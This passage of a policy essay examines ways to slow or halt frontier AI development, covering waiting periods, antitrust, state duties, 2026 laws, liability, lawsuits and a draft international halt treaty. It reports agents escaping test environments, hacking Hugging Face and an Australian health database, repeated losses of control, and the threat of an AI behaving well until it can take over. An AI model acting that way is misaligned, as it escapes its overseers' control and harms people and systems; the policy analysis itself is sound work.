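Lifland stresses that the estimates for the 60 to 90 day wait are very uncertain and fall in the middle of wide ranges. They also assume, generously, that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A rule that covered only significant advances would cause less delay. He thinks the 2 to 3 day figure is slightly too low. Anthropic has promised its 14-day wait only as an experiment, and if its rivals don't wait, one of them may reach these milestones first.

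### The lead over China

An American slowdown also gives Chinese developers time to catch up. If American companies are six months ahead, a measure that delays them by five months uses up nearly all of their lead.

According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of holding China back, mainly export controls on chips. Delaying a release may also reduce the American lead by less than the length of the delay, because Chinese developers have trained their models partly on the outputs of American ones and can't do so with models that haven't been released.

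These replies support a slowdown of months, but they support one of many years only if China slows down too or the United States is willing to be overtaken.

### Whether the companies are protecting themselves

In October 2025, Trump's adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, or getting the government to write rules that protect an established company from competitors. Proposals to slow development are open to the same suspicion because they come from the companies that lead the field.

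The charge that regulation would protect Anthropic from competitors applies to some measures more than others. Small companies would struggle more than Anthropic to pay for compulsory audits. But a waiting period for frontier models alone would not restrict smaller companies, and a capability limit would let them catch up while the leaders wait. Amodei also opposes letting federal law override stricter state laws or weaken companies' liability for harm, though a company seeking protection would normally want both.

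It is easier to suspect self-interest in the choice of measure. If regulators simply compared perplexity per token, Anthropic would appear closer to the limit than OpenAI. OpenAI would then have a reason to favour that measure and Anthropic a reason to criticise it, which is a good argument for having someone other than these companies choose the measure.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

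The Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output, and a joint promise by AI companies to delay new models looks a lot like one. The law also covers research. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled.

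Safety may not be much of a defence against an antitrust claim. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that such competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous construction. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978, holding that a group cannot justify restraining competition by claiming that competition is harmful. Companies that lose private antitrust suits must pay three times the damage they caused.

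A company that slows down by itself runs no such risk. Kaplan says labs could adopt Pachocki's limits "individually", which is safer than signing a pact, although a plaintiff might still cite a series of matching promises as evidence of an agreement. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Newton suggests a waiver that explicitly lets companies collaborate on safety, and thinks it might be worth having despite fears that it would help the leading companies consolidate power.

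A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid most of the legal risk, since companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. The risk is therefore a good reason for companies to be careful about private deals, but not to oppose regulation.

### What the extra time is worth

Lifland mainly objects that these measures would provide months for safety work that will take years. He doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal.

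If controlling superintelligence is hard but people can learn to do it, a delay of a few months is worthwhile. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% and each extra year of safety work cuts it by a tenth. A five-month delay for everyone would lower the risk to about 9.6%, saving about 35 million lives in expectation. Even if superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, the delay would lose about 25 million lives. On these figures, the delay saves more lives than it loses, but almost all of the risk remains.

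As in Bostrom's model, the months could be worth more if they come just after a new AI model finishes training. Lifland also values Anthropic's 14-day wait as practice. A government would find it easier to impose a year-long wait later if companies already knew how to keep a new model out of their research.

If control is impossible, a waiting period would only postpone losing it. Five more months would still matter to the people who lived through them, and governments might use the time to agree not to build superintelligence at all. But unless someone extends the wait, it ends on a fixed date, whatever the tests have found. A capability limit like Pachocki's stays in place until developers reach the safety milestone, so it would become a permanent ban if nobody could ever reach it. But if developers chose an easy milestone, such as a monitor that catches the misbehaviour of today's models,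 they could meet it and go on to build a system that no monitor could control.

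## What governments owe the public, and what the law now requires

A capability limit can bind every developer only if a government enforces it. Companies that privately agree on a limit may break antitrust law, and any of them can leave the agreement. But governments would owe the public a decision about catastrophic AI risk even if no company had asked for one.

Courts work on the principle that nobody should judge their own case. A developer that decides whether its own model is safe enough breaks that principle, because it profits from deciding yes while other people bear most of the danger. An outside evaluator such as METR can judge more impartially but can't enforce its opinion. A government can enforce a decision on every company in its territory, and in a democracy at least some of the people at risk can vote it out. Officials can do this without knowing more about AI than the companies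 do. An inspector usually knows less about a bridge than the engineer who designed it, but drivers still have good reason to want the inspector's approval.

### The duty to protect life

Human rights law already requires many governments to control dangerous activities. The leading European case concerns a rubbish tip in Istanbul. In 1991 an expert report warned that the tip broke regulations and endangered the people living beside it. Two years later, methane in the tip exploded and buried part of the neighbouring slum in refuse. Quimbee's *Öneryildiz v. Turkey* records that 39 people died, including nine members of Maşallah Öneryıldız's family. A Turkish court fined two mayors about €10 each and suspended the fines.

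The European Court of Human Rights held in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) that Turkey had violated the right to life. According to the summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, the duty to protect life applies to "any activity, whether public or not" that could endanger it. States must have laws and an administration that effectively deter threats to life. The court said that for dangerous industries this includes rules on licensing, operation and supervision, and that the public must be able to find out about the danger. *Asserting the Right to Life* explains that a state can be indirectly responsible for what it lets others do because it has the power to regulate everything in its jurisdiction.

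The judges leave governments a wide choice of means and do not demand the impossible. In a case about water sports at a Turkish resort, summarised on Lexploria, they found no breach, partly because local authorities neither knew nor should have known of a real and immediate risk. Governments would struggle to claim they did not know of the risk from AI after so many public warnings from the people who build it, but they could still dispute whether it is immediate. A judge might well accept that further attacks like the one on Hugging Face are an immediate risk, but find the evidence on extinction too contested.

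The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 states, including Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, but not the United States or China. The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Constitution does not generally oblige government to protect people from private violence. The United States has ratified a United Nations treaty that protects the right to life, but Americans cannot enforce it directly in court. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it. People in the two countries where most frontier AI development happens therefore have few legal means of enforcing their strong moral claim to protection.

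### What each kind of rule demands of a government

Governments have five main ways to control a dangerous technology:

| Rule | What officials need to know | What they need to be able to do | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Which companies to ask, and what to ask them | Inspect records and punish false answers | Development continues |
| Mandatory testing | Which tests predict dangerous behaviour | Get access to models, and hire or approve competent testers | Development continues |
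| Power to block | That a dangerous release or training run is coming | Decide quickly and defend the decision in court | Development continues |
| Licensing | What a safe project looks like, in enough detail to write it down | Judge applications and find unlicensed projects | Development waits |
| Liability | What caused a harm, after it has happened | Run courts that can make the company pay | Victims bear the loss |

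Disclosure is the least intrusive option, but officials who can't inspect a company's records learn only what it chooses to reveal. Testing is more demanding because testers need access to the model without its public safeguards, which can hide its capabilities. They also need to know how much they can conclude from a good result.

Officials can examine a finished model before deciding whether to block its release. They must decide whether to block a training run before the model exists, based on the planned amount of computing power, the behaviour of earlier models and the company's safety plan. Officials must also be willing to use these powers. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the same power but at first said it saw no basis for using it, and grounded the aircraft two days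 after China did.

Under licensing, a nuclear plant may not operate until its regulator approves it, whereas a company subject only to a blocking power can go ahead unless someone stops it. Licensing therefore gives better protection when a regulator is slow or short of staff, but it also delays more projects that would have been safe.

### The law in December 2026

California passed the first American law on frontier AI safety, SB 53, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The vetoed bill would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires companies to disclose information. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements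 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Those developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report that includes the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. They must also report serious safety incidents and send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The California Legislature's *SB 53* lets them submit these summaries confidentially.

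The rule on internal use is valuable because much of the danger comes before release. But SB 53 gives the emergency office no power to stop a project, whatever the summaries contain. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, an amount Anthropic took in every eight minutes, on average, in the third quarter of 2026.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)), and the final version is close to California's law. It uses the same compute threshold and covers models developed, deployed or operating in New York (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). Penalties can reach $1 million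 for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Hochul's announcement of the final agreement. The main addition is a new office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The office could respond to a new danger faster than the legislature could pass another law.

The European Union has much stronger powers. According to an August 2026 report in The Next Web, the European Commission has been able since 2 August to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company earned Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in every quarter of a year, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion.

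The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the EU can keep a dangerous product off its market but has little control over the experiments that produce it.

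China already requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch, though those rules focus heavily on political content. On 3 November, its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Those standards could cover training as well as release, but they are not yet law.

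The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety, and President Trump's position has shifted. The Associated Press reported on 14 September that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. Reuters reported that in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

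A task force can advise the president and coordinate agencies, but a new regulator with power over frontier models would need an act of Congress. Democrats won back control of Congress in November and stress the need to regulate AI, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Trump could veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. For now, the federal government relies largely on the voluntary White House accord and on general laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

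### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Earlier in 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure had been the right policy while nobody knew what form the dangers would take, but was no longer enough. He proposed rules like those the FAA applies to aircraft. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The testers could be officials, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

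That power would begin only at release. In November Amodei outlined a broader law that would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits, both to keep AI from improving itself without people and to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. The evaluators and speed limits would apply while a company is still developing a model, so this law would cover much more of the danger.

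Lifland objects that the resulting delays would be far too short. Amodei's timing is also hard to defend given his own account of politics. In the earlier essay he accepted that the most powerful systems might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter rules, but he didn't want us to "get ahead of ourselves". He also wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that current policy was already at least a year behind. A legislature that slow has to start before the danger is plain. It could write the stricter rules now and have them take effect when evaluators find a specified capability.

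Private testers would also have an incentive to be lenient if developers chose and paid them, because a tester that failed too many models would lose customers. Credit rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. The government could remove this incentive by assigning testers to companies and paying the testers from a levy on the industry.

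### Making companies pay for harm

Liability requires less foresight from officials, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has its own reason to look for precautions.

To win a negligence case, a victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. If better monitoring costs $10 million and removes a 1% chance of a $5 billion loss, it prevents $50 million of expected harm, so a company that leaves it out is negligent under this test. But a company that used the best known alignment methods and still lost control of a model might not be negligent. Judges in negligence cases also rarely ask whether the company should have started the project.

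Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner had to pay when his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless himself. American courts apply a similar rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which remain highly risky even when people take reasonable care. If courts or legislators extended the rule to frontier AI, a developer would have to take into account even the harm that no known precaution could prevent, and might decide not to pursue a project as a result.

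Neither rule works for the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and a court values each life at only $1 million, far less than American regulators do. The expected harm is $82 trillion. A company worth $965 billion, as Anthropic was in May, would expect to lose at most 1% of that, or $9.65 billion, which is about one dollar for every $8,500 of expected harm. Even this overstates the deterrent, because no court would be left after an extinction to collect damages. Executives have a reason to avoid extinction because they would die too, but liability adds nothing to it.

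Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been far worse, he would have courts add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the company risked. In simplified form, the penalty would be

P × H ÷ q,

where P is the chance of a catastrophe, H the harm it would do, and q the chance of a near miss that brings the company to court. Suppose a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm and a 1 in 10 chance of a near miss. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the penalty for a near miss is $10 billion. A large developer could pay that, and it would have reason to spend up to $1 billion in advance to remove the risk. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, so that small companies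 could not take risks they were unable to pay for.

With the same probabilities and each life valued at $1 million, the penalty for risking extinction would be $8.2 trillion, which no AI developer could pay. The method also depends on small failures having the same causes as large ones. It suits the Hugging Face attack well, since Amodei wrote that a more capable swarm could have caused catastrophic damage. But if an AI behaved well until it was strong enough to take over, courts would have no near miss to punish.

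American law would also have to change. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said they should seldom reach ten times the compensatory damages. A legislature could instead set a schedule of fines for near misses. Companies would then have a strong reason to hide near misses, so the fines would work only if inspectors could find unreported ones.

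### Two lawsuits over frontier development

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He had served a subpoena on the company in September as part of a formal investigation (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance law, which prohibits conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's safety or rights.

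In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it kept strict control. According to Bonta, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. He also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

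Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The case is at an early stage.

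An injunction would probably matter more than the penalties, which the Unfair Competition Law caps at $2,500 per violation. Penalties for 80 losses of control would total $200,000 if each counted once, but could reach billions if a judge counted every user OpenAI misled. An injunction could control how OpenAI tests its models, which SB 53 does not. But judges disagree about how far nuisance law extends. California courts used it to make paint companies help pay to remove lead paint from homes, while Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply it to an opioid maker in 2021.

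Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, had filed a much more ambitious suit four days earlier against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want one order barring these companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best at the time of filing, and another stopping AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. The title of their suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), does not mention damages, and the nonprofits use the executives' own warnings as evidence. Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from the defendants as of 13 November.

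The nonprofits first have to show that they may sue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, and these groups say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument in 2023, so the right to sue may not be their main difficulty. The order they want is extremely broad, and a judge would have to decide what counts as "more capable" and supervise five companies indefinitely. Many judges would think a legislature should decide such a matter. Even if the nonprofits lose, the suit may force executives to explain under oath why they keep building what they have warned against.

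Other plaintiffs have asked for narrower orders. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that eight states sought in October to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it could ensure that they were aligned with human values. Nobody can currently ensure such alignment, so the order the eight states want would amount to a ban on self-improving models. A separate suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI down. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore be in court both for continuing development and for slowing it down, which is a good reason for legislators to settle what the companies must do.

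### The case against strong regulation

Regulators often lack the knowledge to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, a point Amodei associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can't foresee a new technology's effects until they are hard to manage. Both problems are serious for AI, since even its developers can't measure its dangers well. Governments can gain some of this knowledge by hiring experts. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a public body can test frontier models competently, although it has no power to block them.

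A regulator that lacks experts may end up relying on the industry's. The FAA let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. AI companies can also pay far more than any government, and an official who hopes to work for one later has a reason to be lenient. Better government pay, a waiting period before officials can join a company they regulated, and published reasons for each decision would each reduce the problem but not remove it.

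Regulation can also lead to deaths by delaying useful technology. Amodei writes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he worries that AI's medical discoveries will pile up there. If every AI model had to wait that long, the losses would be enormous. This objection is much weaker against rules that apply only to the few most capable models, because people can keep using the others while those few are under review.

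Perhaps the most worrying objection is that a government could misuse its power. Trump has already told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic because it refused to allow some military and surveillance uses. With a licensing agency, a president could threaten to shut such a company down. A government could also keep the strongest models for itself, and Amodei warns that powerful AI could be "the ultimate tool of autocracy". He would limit the blocking power to his four risks and add protections against political favouritism. Companies should also be able to appeal quickly to a court, and the same safety rules should apply to models that the government builds or orders for itself.

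These objections are strongest against rules that give officials wide discretion. They support narrow powers, outside evidence and review by judges much more than they support leaving the decision to the companies, which also lack the knowledge to measure the risk and have an even more direct interest in the result.

### What one government can ensure

With a new law and enough inspectors, the American government could come close to ensuring that nobody trains a frontier model in the United States without permission. Training one requires an enormous data centre that uses as much electricity as a city and depends on chips from a few suppliers, so a company would struggle to hide it. But regulators would have to keep lowering the compute threshold above which permission is required. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about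 10²⁵ in two years, which many more organisations could afford.

California can regulate the companies based there, but many of their data centres are in other states, and Congress could override California's laws. The European Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it can't protect Europeans from one that escapes during training in America.

Most governments can ensure even less. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs list, among other incidents, an AI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. Australia's government has as much duty to protect its people as the American government, but it has no inspector of its own inside OpenAI. It can secure its hospitals and networks and prepare for failures, but Australians depend largely on decisions made in the United States and China for protection against the most dangerous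 models.

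## Halting the development of superintelligence

A government that can forbid unlicensed training can also forbid all training above a certain size. A halt is a stop to AI development beyond a stated level of capability or computing power, and a pause is a halt meant to be temporary. Most supporters of a halt would let people keep using existing AI and building narrow systems, such as ones that read medical scans. They disagree about who has to stop, for how long, and whether to stop now or wait for a clearer sign of danger.

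### Who would stop, and when

One company can stop by itself, but doing so would probably achieve little. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that if Sam Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, the company and Microsoft would resist and might replace him. If OpenAI did close, another developer would carry on. They conclude that a halt should not need the companies' consent, and that a plan that fails when Altman says no "is no plan at all". They are right that the decision should not belong to the companies, though officials would still need the companies' evidence about what their models can do.

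A single country can stop every company in its territory. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, estimated in 2025 that if the United States halted development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expected another developer to catch up within a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time needed to match the most advanced American AI. Getting from there to superintelligence would take longer, and nobody knows how much longer.

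A halt can last for a set period, as with Amodei's waiting period, or until developers meet stated conditions, as with Pachocki's capability limit. If it depends on conditions, someone has to judge whether developers have met them.

Some people would halt development now. Others would prepare the means to halt it and use them only after a trigger, such as a serious accident. Waiting preserves the benefits of AI for longer and lets governments act on better evidence. But an accident serious enough to alarm people but small enough to survive may never happen. Governments may also ignore the warnings they get. The attack on Hugging Face was a fairly clear warning, and no government ordered a halt. A trigger is therefore much more useful if legislators write it into law beforehand.

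### Proposals since 2023

The best-known early proposal was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes its request that AI labs "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. No frontier developer paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk signed the letter and started xAI the same year.

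The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, replaced the fixed term with conditions. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do so safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in", according to the institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that five Nobel laureates signed the statement, along with religious leaders and politicians from the left and right. The institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures.

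To lift the ban, the Statement requires both a scientific consensus that people can control a superintelligence and public support for building one. Even a system that every scientist thought safe would stay banned if the public rejected it, which fits the argument that nobody may impose such a risk without consent. But the Statement does not specify how large a majority of scientists makes a consensus, which countries' publics must agree, or who would measure agreement. Leaving out these details helped a very mixed group of people to sign it, and legislators would have to settle them.

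In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty" in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. His March 2026 bill, set out in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium*,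 would have stopped the construction of new AI data centres.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

The bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than its title suggests, including any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, a model that OpenAI president Greg Brockman said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If it does, the bill's permanent ban would cover a product already on sale.

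The bill also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with at least one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, which the sponsors have said today's models can automate. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would therefore outlaw existing AI because of what later AI might do. This is a serious problem even for people who want a pause. If the best current models are already illegal, new safety rules could not make them legal again until developers had removed the forbidden abilities, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. Reason also objects that the bill punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones, but this seems less troubling because criminal law often punishes recklessness when lives are at stake.

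The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Now that Democrats have won control, Casar wants the new Congress to pass a "skinny bill" targeting only recursive self-improvement, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. A narrower bill would not affect most existing uses of AI. It would also have to define recursive self-improvement, a term the September bill uses once without defining it.

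### Four paths for governments

In April 2026 MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research compared four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI:

- **Off switch and halt.** Countries together build the legal and technical means to stop AI development, and probably use them.
- **US national project.** The American government races to build superintelligence first and uses it to control AI development everywhere else.
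- **Light touch.** Governments leave most decisions to the companies, roughly as they do now.
- **Threat of sabotage.** Each country threatens to disable any rival's project that goes too far.

MIRI finds only one approach acceptable, which is to build an off switch for AI development and then halt it. A national project could lose control of its own superintelligence, and rivals might go to war to stop it. Light-touch regulation does nothing to prevent loss of control and makes it easier for terrorists to get powerful models. Threats of sabotage could keep AI weak for a while, but each country would have to notice a dangerous project in time, and an attack on a data centre could start a war.

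This ranking depends on MIRI's view that building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction. Someone who put the risk at 1% might prefer a lighter approach but could still want an off switch as a precaution. MIRI points out that countries could start building one without agreeing that they will ever need to use it.

### How an international halt would work

Scher and colleagues wrote a full draft of an international agreement and describe its numbers as best guesses. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would employ the specialists and run the inspections.

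The draft limits the number of computing operations that a developer may use in training. This is a substitute for limiting what a model can do, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Anyone could keep chips equivalent to up to 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, without monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
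|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site | A week to two years |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, apart from approved exceptions | More than two years |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned | More than ten weeks |

The ban would apply to training runs that use more than a hundredth of the computation at which California's safety law begins to apply. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. People could keep using those models but not retrain them heavily. The technical body could allow larger training runs for self-driving cars, medical technology and other uses it judged safe.

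Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s, move it to a declared site and give the technical body a register of its chips. The country would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their chips, and a large data centre could stay where it was. New chips are easier to track than old ones because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

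Inspectors then have to determine whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one, which is called inference. With 2025 methods, chips need to exchange much more data during training than during inference, so connecting them with slow cables could prevent large training runs while still allowing inference. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun a sample of the work a site declared. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

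**Limiting research.** Better algorithms would let developers build stronger models without exceeding the limit. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that would take 16 H100s two years to train today would, a year from now, take them eight months. The draft therefore bans research into more capable general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading training across many small sites. Each country would have to punish violations, and inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. The draft estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. The draft admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but without the restriction, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers.

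Under the draft, a country that suspected another of cheating could request a surprise inspection, and the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. The main weakness is that the executive council must approve each one unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries use their own spies and satellites and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

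**Enforcement.** Countries would normally start with sanctions. If a member has credible evidence that someone is using a facility to develop superintelligence, the draft lets it sabotage, seize or bomb the facility as a last resort, even in a country that never signed. Members would agree not to retaliate, but a country outside the agreement would have made no such promise, and if it had nuclear weapons, the strike could itself cause a catastrophe. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but that right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is hardly an armed attack.

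**Withdrawal.** A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions, and the draft's terms are meant to make that course much harder.

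The proposed halt would have no end date. The proposal suggests lifting it once alignment researchers have had years of success in solving problems and agree on which methods work, and once the world has a single, monitored project to build advanced AI carefully. Meeting these conditions could take decades, according to the proposal.

### Why waiting makes a halt harder

A government that decides in five years that it wants a halt may find that it can no longer enforce one. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes fifteen ways this could happen and grades how hard each would be to reverse:

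| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Nobody can track existing chips; nobody can track new ones | Owners learn to deceive the monitors |
| Training limits | Algorithms keep improving; a new method needs far less computation | Training spreads across small sites; research limits fail | |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains one; someone releases one; one spreads by itself | | |
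| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries, or the US and China go to war | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody is willing to enforce the rules |

The political obstacles to a halt are mostly easier to reverse than the technical ones. A new government can accept inspectors whom its predecessor refused, but nobody can remove the knowledge of a better algorithm once researchers have it.

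Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. According to Barnett, the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need fewer than 10²⁴, the draft agreement's limit, in about four years at the slow rate and about thirteen months at the fast one. If the fast estimate is right, governments have very little time to set an effective limit.

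Training the first dangerous model may be the most important point of no return. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. Inspectors can watch a modest number of giant data centres, but clusters of a few chips could be almost anywhere. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because ordinary training makes many copies of the weights, the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and nobody can prove to a rival country that no copy survives.

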